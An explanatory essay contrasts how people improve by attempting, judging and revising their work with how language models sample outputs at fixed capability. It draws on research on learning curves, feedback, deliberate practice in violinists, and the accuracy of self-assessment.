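# How people improve by judging their own work, compared with models that generate outputs at fixed capability

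## Improving at a task and producing one output

People get better at a task by making an attempt, judging it, changing something and trying again. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns while its developer trains it. After training ends, producing one output does not by itself improve the next. People who want better work from the model often ask for many outputs and keep the best. Developers have also added ways for models to revise their work, keep notes and train on their own best outputs, which makes the process more like how people improve.

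Ruth and a language model are each assigned an essay arguing that her town's library should open on Sundays. Each has to write the first paragraph.

### Four steps

Ruth's way of getting better at openings has four steps in it.

1. *Attempt.* She makes one try at the task, from nothing to a finished paragraph. It starts by observing that libraries have mattered to society for centuries.
2. *Judgment.* She reads it back and sees that the same sentence could open any essay about any library.
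3. *Change.* She cuts the sentence and starts with the locked door at two o'clock on a Sunday afternoon.
4. *Retention.* A month later she has to write about bus fares, and the sentence about buses mattering for centuries never reaches the page.

Judgment needs feedback, meaning information about how good the attempt was. It can come from the world (the council votes the proposal down), from another judge (a teacher writes "vague" in the margin), or from Ruth herself, which is self-evaluation. Self-evaluation takes the least effort and is always available, so its quality matters a lot.

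People often manage some of the steps without the others. A typist who has used two fingers for thirty years has made many attempts without changing technique. Someone can know exactly what is wrong with a paragraph and not know how to fix it. A student can fix every fault a teacher marks in an essay and make the same faults the next week, in which case the only missing step is retention.

The four steps also don't have to happen in order. The writing researchers Linda Flower and John Hayes proposed in 1981 that writing consists of planning, translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing, and that any of these can happen during any other. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, finds that this account still fits, since writers plan mid-sentence and can revise before putting a word on the page. Hayes, in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, later dropped planning and reviewing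 from his model as separate processes, and added working memory and motivation. Ruth, for example, judges half-formed sentences and abandons them before typing, so even her first draft involves some revision.

### Better writing and better writers

The same steps make up two different loops, depending on what changes and where the change lasts.

When Ruth revises an essay, she writes a draft, judges it, changes the text and judges it again, all within one task. The lasting result is the revised text. Learning across attempts takes longer and changes Ruth herself, so that she does better on a later essay because of what she learned from an earlier one.

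In *The Idea of a Writing Center* (1984), Stephen North, who directed the writing center at the State University of New York at Albany, based an argument on this difference. He complained about a colleague who sent students to the center to get their papers "cleaned up", and about the occasional student who left her paper at the reception desk and said she would collect it in an hour. Doing what they wanted would have improved many papers, but North wanted "to produce better writers, not better writing", so he used each paper to work on the process that had produced it.

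A person can improve one output without getting better at the task, or get better at the task without improving that output. A student who picks up a paper that someone else has corrected has a better paper but has learned almost nothing. If the student instead writes a bad essay, works out why it is bad and throws it away, the student has learned something but has no essay. Usually each kind of improvement helps the other, since revising a page is one way writers discover what they habitually do wrong. But measuring only the final page in an experiment doesn't show whether the writer also improved.

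People learn continually, without having to switch into a learning mode. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks the adjective adds nothing. "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase," he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. That seems right for people and animals, but language models are an exception because they normally learn in a special phase.

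### What a model does when someone asks it once

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) explains that the model gets these probabilities by learning to guess the next word. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities, and is its nearest equivalent to practice. Once training ends, ordinary use doesn't change the weights.

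The software around the model generates the library paragraph one token at a time. It feeds the model the request, receives a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the paragraph is complete. The model's context is the text it can read during this process: the instructions, the request, anything the user has pasted in, and the output so far.

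A language model can pick the next token in several ways, which the University of Washington lecture slides *Large Language Models* illustrate with the words "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and the resulting sentence describes Paris as the capital of France. Pure sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it occasionally picks very unlikely words. In the slides, it continues the sentence with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, such as those that together hold 90 percent of the probability, and the resulting sentence describes Paris as known for its stunning architecture.

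A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest tokens. If the model gives a token *w* the score *s*(*w*), then at temperature *T* the probability of drawing *w* is

P(*w*) = exp(*s*(*w*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*(*w′*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens the model knows. Take three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Halve the temperature and the top token's share rises to 87 percent; double it and the share falls to 51. A low temperature therefore makes outputs more alike. It does not make them better in any general way, since the most probable opening for an essay about a library may well be the one about centuries.

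The probability of a whole paragraph is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. So the weights, the context and the sampling settings define a probability distribution over every paragraph the model could produce, and each output is one draw from it.

If someone sends the same request again in a fresh conversation, the model draws the second paragraph from the same distribution as the first, so the two have the same expected quality score. By symmetry, each is equally likely to beat the other, so the chance that the second is better is at most one half. (With greedy decoding nothing is random, and the second paragraph should be identical to the first.) Ruth wrote her second draft after reading her first, so the chance that hers is better can exceed one half.

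Best-of-N can get a better paragraph out of a model even when its output distribution is fixed. The model generates N candidates for the same task, and a judge (a person, a program or a model) picks the one it prefers.

One-shot generation means producing a single output, with no second attempt and no selection. Models such as GPT-4 usually did this in one pass through the text. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, compared this to asking a person to write an essay from start to finish without backspacing, according to DZone's *How AI Agentic Workflows Could Drive More AI*. In his letter in The Batch's *One Agent for Many Worlds* (2024), Ng recommended prompting a model several times instead, to build up to a better output.

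"One-shot" is now a matter of degree, because a current model may reason at length before it answers. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes Claude trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail before the answer begins, and developers cannot turn this off on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI says such reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The model's first paragraph about the library may therefore come after a lot of text that no reader sees, much as Ruth's first draft comes after sentences she rejected in her head. The symmetry argument still holds, because the reasoning is part of each draw and two identical requests in separate conversations are still two independent draws.

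### What the model keeps

A model has fixed capability when its weights do not change and it keeps nothing from earlier attempts. Such a model can still use what a user wrote earlier in a conversation, because the software supplies the whole conversation again at every turn. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, describes this as the standard arrangement. A programmer can even make up earlier replies from Claude and include them in the history. An option now in trial lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a short time, but the model still receives the text in the same way.

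This also means that the distribution stays the same only as long as the context does. If Ruth's teacher pastes the model's first paragraph back in with the comment "vague", the weights don't change, but the next paragraph comes from a different distribution, one that depends on the first paragraph and the comment. The new paragraph may be better or worse.

Boaz Barak (2023), in *Memento and Large Language Models*, compared models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who remembers his life before a violent attack but cannot form new memories, and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* uses the same medical condition as an analogy and attributes the problem in models to the lack of a pathway from context to weights. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as a 300-page book, and a model can learn a new notation or writing style from a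 handful of examples in it. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves the text or trains the model again.

If anything, the comparison overstates what a model retains. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that Henry Molaison, the real patient Barak mentions alongside the film, got better over several days at tracing a star in a mirror, though he did not remember doing it before. A model with fixed weights and an empty context does not keep even that kind of improvement from one session to the next.

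Notes help the man in the film, and they can help a model. ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, stored facts about a user, such as that she was vegetarian, and added them to the context of every conversation (AI Engineer, 2026). A model with such a list no longer has fixed capability in the strict sense, even though its weights haven't changed. But knowing that Ruth is vegetarian won't help it write about libraries. Notes only help a model learn across attempts if they record something it learned from an earlier one.

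### A polished page beside a first sample

Ruth's finished opening and the model's first sample result from very different amounts and kinds of work. If a reader prefers Ruth's, that alone does not show that she is the better writer of openings.

Ruth's page is the result of a revision loop. She may have written six drafts, of which the reader sees only the last. She may also have written another opening, about a boy doing his homework in the bus shelter because the library was shut, and rejected it in favor of the locked door. People often select among candidates this way. Ruth also learned from years of other essays what a dull opening looks like. The model's sample has not been judged by anyone or anything outside the model, or chosen over other samples. The model trained on far more text than Ruth could read in a lifetime, but that training is over, and writing about the library adds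 nothing to it.

Someone who needs an opening paragraph by tonight can reasonably take whichever text is better. But comparing the two texts is a poor way to learn how people and models work. Ruth may have won because she revises well, because she chose well between two openings, or because she spent four hours on it and the model spent eight seconds. A win for the model would be just as hard to interpret. It would show that one of the model's samples was better than one page of Ruth's, but not whether Ruth would beat the model next year.

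Fairer comparisons match the work done on each side. A paragraph Ruth wrote in one go should be compared with a single sample from the model. Her sixth draft should be compared with a paragraph the model has also revised, or with the best of many candidates, taking into account the time and computation each required. Learning is measured by the change from a first essay to a tenth of similar difficulty. At fixed capability, the model's expected change is zero, however good its first essay was. Ruth could improve a lot, but writing ten essays does not guarantee it. If she never finds out which openings work, her tenth may be no better than her first.

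## How practice with feedback changes what a person can do

A violin student practicing alone attempts a passage, judges the result and changes something many times in an hour. Psychologists have studied this loop more closely in music than in writing, partly because music schools have taught students one at a time for centuries and the students can estimate how long they practiced.

### From one attempt to the next

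Suppose the student keeps rushing a passage. To fix it, she needs a goal: the sound of the passage played in time. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes this goal as a mental representation and notes that it is hard to form, because the student has to imagine a performance she can't yet produce. She then plays the passage, compares it with the sound she imagined, picks a difference to work on, and plays it again. If she can't hear that she is rushing, she has no reason to slow down, and another fifty repetitions may only strengthen the habit.

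Weekly lessons add a slower feedback loop to the student's own practice. Her teacher listens to her play, points out the errors she missed, and sets the next goal. According to Ericsson and Harwell, the teacher also refines the student's mental representation, so that next week she can catch those errors herself. A good lesson therefore improves her judgment as well as her playing, which matters because people often judge their own work inaccurately.

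Practice with feedback has a lasting benefit only if the student retains something from it. Anderson (1982) gave an influential account of what is retained. A beginner has to recall and interpret facts one at a time. A new driver, for example, remembers that the clutch goes down before the gear lever moves, presses the clutch, then remembers what to do with the lever. Practice turns these facts into procedures through a two-part process Anderson calls knowledge compilation. Composition merges a series of steps into one, and proceduralization builds the fact into the step, so the driver no longer has to recall it. She can then change gear while talking, and may have trouble listing what she did.

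In Anderson's account, people keep improving after they have acquired the procedures for a skill. The procedures get stronger with use and become more selective, so that people apply them in the right situations. He estimated that it takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice to become reasonably proficient in any significant cognitive skill.

People also forget between attempts. According to Anderson (1999), the time a person takes to retrieve something grows as *A* + *B*·*T*^*d*, where *T* is the time since they studied it and *d* is the rate of decay. So the violinist will probably begin Tuesday's practice a little worse than she finished Monday's. She has still learned something if her first attempt on Tuesday is better than her first on Monday.

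### Learning curves

If a person does the same task over and over, the time she needs usually drops quickly at first and then more slowly. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that a power law describes this drop:

time = *a* + *b*·*n*^(−*c*).

Here *n* is the number of the attempt, *a* is the time the person would approach after unlimited practice, *b* is the amount of time that practice can remove, and *c* is the learning rate. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued for an exponential curve instead:

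time = *a* + *b*·e^(−*cn*).

The formulas look alike but imply very different amounts of practice. For example, a person might need 10 seconds per problem at the start and be able to get down to 2 eventually, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 8. In this example, *c* is 0.5 in the power law and 0.069 in the exponential.

| Time per problem | Attempts needed under the power law | Attempts needed under the exponential |
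|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0 (before practice) |
| 6 seconds | 4 | 10 |
| 4 seconds | 16 | 20 |
| 3 seconds | 64 | 30 |
| 2.5 seconds | 256 | 40 |

On an exponential curve, every attempt removes the same share of the remaining gap, about 7 percent in this example. On a power curve, that share shrinks from about 5 percent at the tenth attempt to half a percent at the hundredth. A power curve therefore means that the person is getting worse at learning the task, whereas on an exponential curve their gains shrink only because they have less left to improve.

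Newell and Rosenbloom looked at 15 experiments, on tasks from motor skills to problem solving, and a power law fitted better than an exponential curve in all 15. But they had averaged the times across people before fitting the curves, and averaging can make a group's curve look like a power law even when each person's curve is exponential.

A group's average improvement can slow down even when each learner keeps closing a constant share of the gap between her current time and her best possible time. Suppose two learners both start with a gap of 8 seconds. The fast learner halves her gap every 5 attempts, and the slow learner halves hers every 20. Their average gap falls by 72 percent over the first 20 attempts, 55 percent over the next 20, and 51 percent over the 20 after that. The average slows down because both learners contribute to the early improvement, but later only the slow one has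 much left to improve.

With enough learners, the average of their exponential curves can match a power function exactly. If the learning rate *c* varies across people according to a gamma distribution (a common skewed distribution over positive numbers) with shape *k* and scale *θ*, then the average of e^(−*cn*) is (1 + *θn*)^(−*k*). This is a power function for a learner who seems to have practiced before the experiment began, even though nobody in the group follows a power law.

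Heathcote and his colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each person separately, and in 17 data sets the exponential fitted better for most people. The exponential could have done better just by being a more flexible formula, so Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, reanalysed the same data with a method that accounts for flexibility. They preferred some form of exponential in 15 of the 17 data sets and the standard power law in none. The power law also gave some strange estimates. For one person learning a sequence of key presses, it implied that long practice would reduce the time to 0.11 seconds, while the exponential gave a believable 1.71 seconds.

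Evans and colleagues also found that in 13 of the 17 data sets, improvement started slowly and sped up before it slowed down. One cause may be a change of method. In alphabet arithmetic, people check statements such as "F + 9 = O" by counting nine letters on from F. After enough repetitions, they remember the answer instead. In one experiment on this task, 71 percent of the practice records contained a sharp jump, and about half of all the records also had occasional returns to the slow method. Even the formula with a slow start fit those records badly.

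So a smooth curve describes a person getting faster at one method better than it describes a person finding a better method. Writers probably often improve by finding better methods. Ruth, the essay writer, stopped opening with remarks about the centuries after noticing the problem once, and a gradual curve would not have predicted when. The 17 data sets also measure how quickly people respond in tasks such as mental arithmetic and visual search, so they can't show what curve the quality of an essay follows, or whether it follows one.

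For a model at fixed capability, the corresponding curve is flat.

### What feedback does

Telling people how they are doing improves their performance on average. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effects from 23,663 observations and found an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, which puts a typical person who received feedback ahead of about 66 percent of those who did not. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse.

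Chance variation between samples can't explain that large a share. Kluger and DeNisi also found no evidence of an average difference between news of success and news of failure, so the explanation doesn't seem to be that praise helps and criticism hurts. They suggested that feedback tends to help when it directs a person's attention to the details of the task, and helps less as attention moves toward the self. The violinist can act on "You rush the third bar" more easily than on "You're less musical than the others in your year", which mostly gives her something to worry about. Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary, but it fits the mechanism above, in which feedback helps by identifying an error that the learner can then correct.

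Feedback can also raise performance without teaching anything, for instance by making people try harder while they are receiving it. *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback* (Adam and Vogel, 2018) describes an experiment designed to separate this effect from learning. People saw six colored squares for a quarter of a second, waited one second, then tried to report all six colors. Most people usually manage about three, but on roughly 12 percent of trials they do no better than chance. One group practiced for six one-hour sessions and earned points after each trial, or lost points if they did very badly. Another group practiced for the same time without feedback.

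Practice clearly improved performance in this task. The group that received points as feedback did even better in some sessions, but this advantage disappeared when everyone took a final test without points. The learning didn't carry over to tests of visual search, attention or abstract reasoning. Feedback also slightly reduced people's accuracy in saying which of their answers were guesses, so it did not teach them to judge their own work.

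Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued that many common ideas about how and when to practice are incomplete or wrong, because teachers tend to judge a method by how well students do during training. Some methods that speed up improvement in training leave people worse off later, and some that slow it down help them in the long run. Researchers on movement skills therefore measure performance during practice (acquisition), after a delay (retention), and on a changed version of the task (transfer).

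*Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) combined 29 studies, with 1,147 participants in total, to test whether it helps to let learners decide when to receive feedback. During practice, learners who chose did 0.20 standard deviations better than those who did not, but the confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.41) included zero. The difference was 0.63 after a delay and 0.68 on transfer tests.

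In many of the studies, each learner in the comparison group was paired with a learner who chose when to get feedback, and received feedback on the same trials. When only these comparisons were counted, the benefits were about the same, at 0.70 for retention and 0.65 for transfer.

If those numbers are right, control over feedback matters a good deal, and a teacher who looked only at the practice session would probably miss it.

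However, Wang and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the retention and transfer results, meaning that small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Dropping any one study hardly changed the averages, but that check can't detect unpublished studies. Earlier analyses that corrected for such bias cast doubt on the benefit. The true effect may well be smaller than 0.6 and could be close to zero.

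### The violinists of Berlin and Cleveland

The best-known research on practice compares people with each other. In 1993 K. Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study of 30 violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Ten had professors who thought they could become international soloists, ten were good students from the same department, and ten came from the music education department, which had lower entry standards. The researchers asked each student how many hours a week they had practiced alone in every year since taking up the violin, and used the answers to estimate their total hours of practice.

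Ericsson and his colleagues found that better performers had practiced more. They concluded that differences in what they called deliberate practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among experts. In *Outliers*, Malcolm Gladwell later turned the finding into the rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours. Ericsson rejected that number and estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

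The interviewers in Berlin may have known which group each student belonged to, and could have unintentionally influenced the answers. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study in Cleveland with 39 violinists. This time the interviewers did not know the students' groups, and the students did not know there were groups. The average hours of solo practice by age 18 were as follows:

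| Group | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the good violinists had practiced more than the best ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups had practiced about twice as much as the less accomplished group. Group membership accounted for 26 percent of the variation in practice hours, compared with 48 percent in Berlin.

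Thirteen people per group is a small sample, so the study can't show that practice makes no difference between good and best violinists. But it counts against one of the stronger claims from 1993, that a person who has practiced less cannot catch up with the best people who started earlier and kept practicing. One of the best violinists in Cleveland had practiced 3,978 hours by age 18, while one in the good group had practiced 21,268. The violinists estimated these hours from memory, and students in both studies overestimated their current practice compared with their diaries. The overestimate was similar across groups, though, so it probably doesn't explain the pattern.

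### How much practice explains

Researchers usually report the share of variance in performance that practice explains, which is the square of the correlation between the two. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, review an analysis of 88 studies in which that share was 14 percent overall. It was 24 percent in games, 23 percent in music, 20 percent in sports, 5 percent in education and 1 percent in the professions. Hambrick and colleagues conclude that practice matters but leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

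Platz, Kopiez and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of deliberate practice on musical achievement*, found a stronger link between practice and achievement in music. Of 102 studies, they kept the 13 that measured both relevant practice and musical achievement well enough, with 788 participants in total. The correlation was 0.61, which corresponds to 37 percent of the variance in achievement.

Part of the gap between 23 and 37 percent comes from a correction for measurement error. People misremember their hours and judges mark performances inconsistently, and both errors weaken the observed correlation. The standard correction divides that correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.59, and the share of variance explained rises from 25 to 35 percent.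 Hambrick and his colleagues got 30 percent when they applied such a correction to eight music studies. On music, the two camps disagree more about whether a third of the variance is a lot than about the numbers.

Ericsson and Harwell object to what the 88 studies counted as practice. They define deliberate practice as individual training that a qualified teacher designs, with a clear goal, immediate feedback and repeated attempts. Purposeful practice is practice that people design for themselves, such as studying chess positions alone. Naive practice includes playing tennis with friends or doing one's job. A weak correlation is unsurprising if studies count all of these hours together, and the 1 percent for professions might mean only that years in a job are a poor measure of training. After Ericsson and Harwell removed the studies that did not meet their criteria for deliberate or purposeful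 practice, practice explained 29 percent of the variance in the remaining studies, or 61 percent after correction.

The increase from 29 to 61 implies that the reliabilities of the two measures multiply to about 0.48, so the higher figure depends heavily on how much error the researchers assume.

The argument about definitions also has a problem. Hambrick and colleagues collected passages in which Ericsson sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowed performers to design it themselves. He also rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had earlier cited as support for deliberate practice. The Berlin study had asked only about solitary practice, whoever designed it. Macnamara and Maitra asked about both solitary practice and practice designed by a teacher. Teacher-designed practice explained no more of the difference in performance than solitary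 practice did, and the violinists rated it slightly less relevant to improving.

Ericsson and Harwell have a stronger argument when they say that hours are a crude measure. An hour the violinist spends listening for errors counts the same as an hour she spends playing through her favorite pieces. Platz and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that their own figure may be too low for this reason. But researchers would have to measure the quality of practice to find out how much it adds.

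### Improvement within a person and differences between people

The dispute runs together two questions: whether practice improves a person, and whether it explains why some people are better than others.

Both sides of the dispute over deliberate practice agree that practice improves people. In an early experiment by Ericsson and his colleagues, a college student who could repeat back about 7 random digits practiced for more than 200 hours and reached 79. Hambrick and colleagues, among the strongest critics of the deliberate practice view, cite this example themselves and call it uncontroversial that training is necessary for expertise and can produce massive gains.

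Even when everyone in a group improves with practice, the people who practiced most can be the worst in the group, for instance because slow learners put in extra hours to keep up. Among 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, players who had practiced more tended to have higher ratings, and practice explained 18 percent of the variance in ratings. But those who became masters took anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to reach that level, so some apparently improved almost eight times as fast as others.

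The explained share also depends on how much practice varies within the group. Suppose a person's skill is *S* = *A* + *gH*, where *A* is where she started, *g* is the gain per hour and *H* is her hours of practice. If *A* and *H* are independent and *g* is the same for everyone, the share of variance that practice explains is

*g*²·var(*H*) / (var(*A*) + *g*²·var(*H*)).

The share of differences in skill that practice explains depends on how much practice time varies between people, as well as on how much each hour helps. If everyone gains 10 points per thousand hours, and starting skill has a standard deviation of 10 points and is unrelated to practice time, then practice explains half the variance in skill when the standard deviation of practice time is 1,000 hours. It explains about 4 percent when that standard deviation is 200 hours, and nothing when everyone practices for the same time.

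This is why a low share doesn't show that practice is ineffective. It doesn't show that talent accounts for the rest either, because the remainder includes measurement error, the quality of practice and teaching, and anything else that differs between people. Ericsson and Harwell report that genetic studies have so far explained remarkably little of the remainder, apart from height and body size. A high share would be ambiguous too, since children who do well early may get more encouragement and practice more as a result.

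Among elite athletes, practice explained only 1 percent of the differences in performance. This counts against the 1993 paper's claim that practice separates even elite performers from each other, though the figure may be low partly because elite athletes differ little in performance. The figure also doesn't measure how much each athlete benefits from training.

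## How well people judge their own work

Ruth cut her sentence about the centuries because she could tell it was weak. If she had liked it, she would have kept it no matter how many drafts she wrote. Self-evaluation can lead to improvement only if a person's opinion of an attempt depends at least partly on how good the attempt is.

### Knowing one's level and comparing one's attempts

Someone can know how good she is overall, for example that her essays are about average for her class. She can also know which of her own attempts is better. People can have either kind of knowledge without the other.

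Suppose Ruth writes two openings that a fair reader would score 40 and 55 out of 100. She overrates everything she writes by 30 points, so she scores them 70 and 85. She still keeps the better opening, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change their order. Daniel also writes openings worth 40 and 55, but he scores them 50 and 45. His average score is exactly right, but he discards the better opening because he ranks the two in the wrong order.

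Ruth's comparisons don't have to be very accurate, either. Say she tries small changes to a paragraph, each equally likely to make it one point better or one point worse, and keeps a change only if she thinks it helped. If she judges correctly with probability *p*, her average gain per change tried is

*p*/2 − (1 − *p*)/2 = *p* − 1/2.

If she is right two times out of three, she gains a sixth of a point per change, or 10 points over 60 changes. If she is right half the time, she gains nothing, and if she is usually wrong, the paragraph gets steadily worse. The calculated gain doesn't depend on her opinion of her overall level.

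That opinion still affects other decisions, such as when to stop and whether to ask for help. If Ruth thinks her 55-point opening deserves 85, she may never try the 60 changes.

### How well people know their level

Most research on self-assessment tests whether people who rate themselves highly are actually good. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The data cover more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014), though some may be counted in more than one meta-analysis.

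The average correlation between self-ratings and ability was 0.29. If both follow bell curves, then when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating is better about 59 percent of the time. The table applies the same conversion to each kind of ability.

| Ability | Correlation | How often the higher self-rater is better |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign languages | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic work | 0.33 | 61% |
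| Sports | 0.31 | 60% |
| Job skills | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory | 0.15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills, such as spotting lies | 0.09 | 53% |

Zell and Krizan think feedback explains some of the spread. People who speak a foreign language constantly find out whether others understand them, while people who judge from someone's face whether he is lying rarely learn if they were right. But feedback can't explain all of it. *Investigating people's metacognitive insight into their own face abilities* cites correlations of 0.39 and 0.47 between self-ratings and tests of face recognition and matching, even though someone who confuses two actors on television may never find out.

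People were also more accurate about simple tasks (0.32) than about complex ones (0.20), and more accurate when the measure was an objective test (0.30) than when it was someone's opinion (0.22). An essay is complex and its grade is an opinion, so Ruth's rating of herself as a writer probably isn't very informative. The correlations may be low partly because teachers and supervisors make errors too. In ten meta-analyses that reported results both ways, correcting for measurement error raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35, which is still modest.

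People rated themselves hardly more accurately after doing a task than before it. The correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.27 beforehand and 0.29 afterward. Zell and Krizan suggest that people who think they are good at something find the task easier than others who do equally well, so doing it confirms what they already believed.

Friends don't seem to judge a person's intelligence much better than the person does. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* reports that peers' estimates of a person's intelligence correlate with test scores at between 0.22 and 0.27. Zell and Krizan report a correlation of 0.33 for people's estimates of their own intellectual ability.

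All these correlations compare people with each other, so they would be the same even if everyone overrated themselves by 30 points. They also don't show whether Ruth can tell her better opening from her worse one.

### Unskilled and unaware

The most famous claim about self-assessment is that people who are bad at something don't know it. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell students on humor, logic and grammar and asked them how they compared with their classmates. Across four experiments, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people often need the same knowledge to do a task and to judge it. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and fail to notice them.

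However, the pattern could have a purely statistical cause. In the logic experiment, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, and the top quarter thought they had answered 14.0. The true averages were 9.6 and 16.9. If everyone guesses about 14, the worst students will overestimate their scores and the best will underestimate them, whatever the reason for the guesses. This is regression to the mean. When two measures are only weakly related, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other.

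Percentile ranks make the error look larger than raw scores do. Scientific American points out that the bottom quarter has an average rank of 12.5 by definition, so a guess of 62 is wrong by almost 50 points. In the logic experiment, the same students overestimated their raw scores by less than 5 questions out of 20.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection about regression and replied that regression alone would make the best students as wrong as the worst, whereas the worst were much further off. This reply is weak because regression can combine with a general tendency for people to think they are better than average. In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that the two together are enough to explain the results. Suppose students put themselves at the 66th percentile on average, as they did in the humor experiment, and their estimates rise by only 2 points for every 10 points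 of true rank. Then the bottom quarter will put themselves at about the 58th percentile, which is 46 points too high, and the top quarter at about the 73rd, which is 14 points too low, although neither group has any special deficit. In the humor experiment, the bottom quarter did put themselves at the 58th percentile.

Several weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked the best and worst students to grade five classmates' tests. The best students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the worst students' grades. So the weaker students were also worse at judging other people's work, which vanity about themselves couldn't explain.

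In the last experiment, 140 students solved ten logic puzzles, and a random half of them then took a lesson of about ten minutes on solving such puzzles. All the students then marked which of their own answers they thought were right. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson judged 9.3 of their 10 answers accurately, compared with only 3.5 for those who hadn't. Those who had taken it also lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the lesson changed their judgment of work they had already finished.

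Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, later found in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008) that poor performers still overestimated themselves outside the laboratory and when they had an incentive to be accurate. This addresses a different worry, that the students hadn't tried very hard to guess well.

The gap between the 12th percentile and the 62nd is therefore poor evidence that unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own work. The claim that skill and judgment depend on the same knowledge has better support, including from a face-matching task. In *Face matching and metacognition*, people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person and rated their confidence in each decision. The better people were at the task, the better their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

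People can also judge a skill well without having it. Kruger and Dunning mention basketball coaches, who understand the game very well but may be unable to dunk. Writing seems to fall between grammar and basketball, since most readers can recognize a dull opening but far fewer can write a good one.

### Finding faults in a draft

The education researchers Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter divided revision into comparing the text with what the writer intended, diagnosing the problem, and choosing a way to fix it. A writer might feel that her second paragraph drags (comparison) without seeing that it makes the same point as the first (diagnosis).

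In 1983 Scardamalia and Bereiter had ninety students in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades write stories or essays one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the students chose one of eleven ready-made evaluations, explained their choice, and then chose one of six ways to respond. Students in all three grades mostly chose evaluations that fitted the sentence, so even fourth graders could often tell when something was wrong. But only the eighth graders, on average, could give a good reason for their choice.

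Adult writers differ mostly in the size of the faults they look for. Sommers (1980), in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, found that college students mostly changed words and lacked "strategies for handling the whole essay", while experienced writers looked for the shape of their argument. Faigley and Witte (1981) compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students mostly made surface changes. Experts revising the inexperienced students' essays made more changes that would alter a summary of the text.

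The experts made fewer changes to their own essays than the advanced students did. With six people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, but it fits later work by John Hayes and his colleagues, who recorded writers thinking aloud. Experts spent more of their effort evaluating and changing their plans, so they could fix faults before writing them down, and a count of corrections on the draft would not include those fixes.

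Hayes and his colleagues also found that novices were less likely to work out the gist of a text, the writer's intention, or what a reader would need. A writer who reads only sentence by sentence can find a misspelling but will probably miss a disorganized argument.

Many writers believe they miss more faults in their own work than in other people's, but the evidence is mixed. In *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws*, fifth graders corrected a somewhat smaller share of their own errors than of errors researchers had planted in a text, but they corrected many of both. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a child may have made an error by not knowing the rule, and would then miss it in anyone's text.

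Proofreading experiments with adults avoid some of this problem by using the same kinds of errors in both texts. One found that people did worse on text they had produced themselves because they were extremely familiar with it. Two later eye-tracking experiments found no reliable disadvantage, even after participants had studied their own text until they knew it very well. Any disadvantage is probably small for typing errors.

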